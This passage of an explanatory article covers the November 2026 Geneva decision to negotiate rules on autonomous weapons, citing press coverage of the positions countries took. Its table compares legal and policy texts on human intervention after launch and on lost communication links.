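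On 21 November the conference agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether they would be legally binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. A diplomat from a country in favour called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition, while The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the decision as opening the way to an agreement.

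Both descriptions are fair because the group now has a task beyond discussion, but the countries that resisted a treaty can still refuse one in 2028. Until then, a navy planning a patrol like the one in the strait follows the existing law of war and its own government's policy.

The table sets out what each text requires once a weapon is on its way.

| Text | Binding? | Must a person be able to intervene after launch? | Does it address a lost link? |
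|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Yes, on countries that have joined | Disputed; people must stop an attack once a problem becomes apparent | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | On the American armed forces only | Not in general; yes for weapons classed as operator-supervised | Partly, as a possible cause of failure |
| UN draft, December 2025 | No | No; a weapon that deactivates itself is enough | No |
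| UN final report, September 2026 | No | It requires control and human judgment, which governments interpret differently | Not among the topics in the chair's summary |
| Geneva decision, November 2026 | It commits governments to talks | Undecided | Undecided |
| British policy | No, it is national policy | No; limits set beforehand can be enough | Not specifically |
| Russia's stated position | No | Each government decides | Not specifically |
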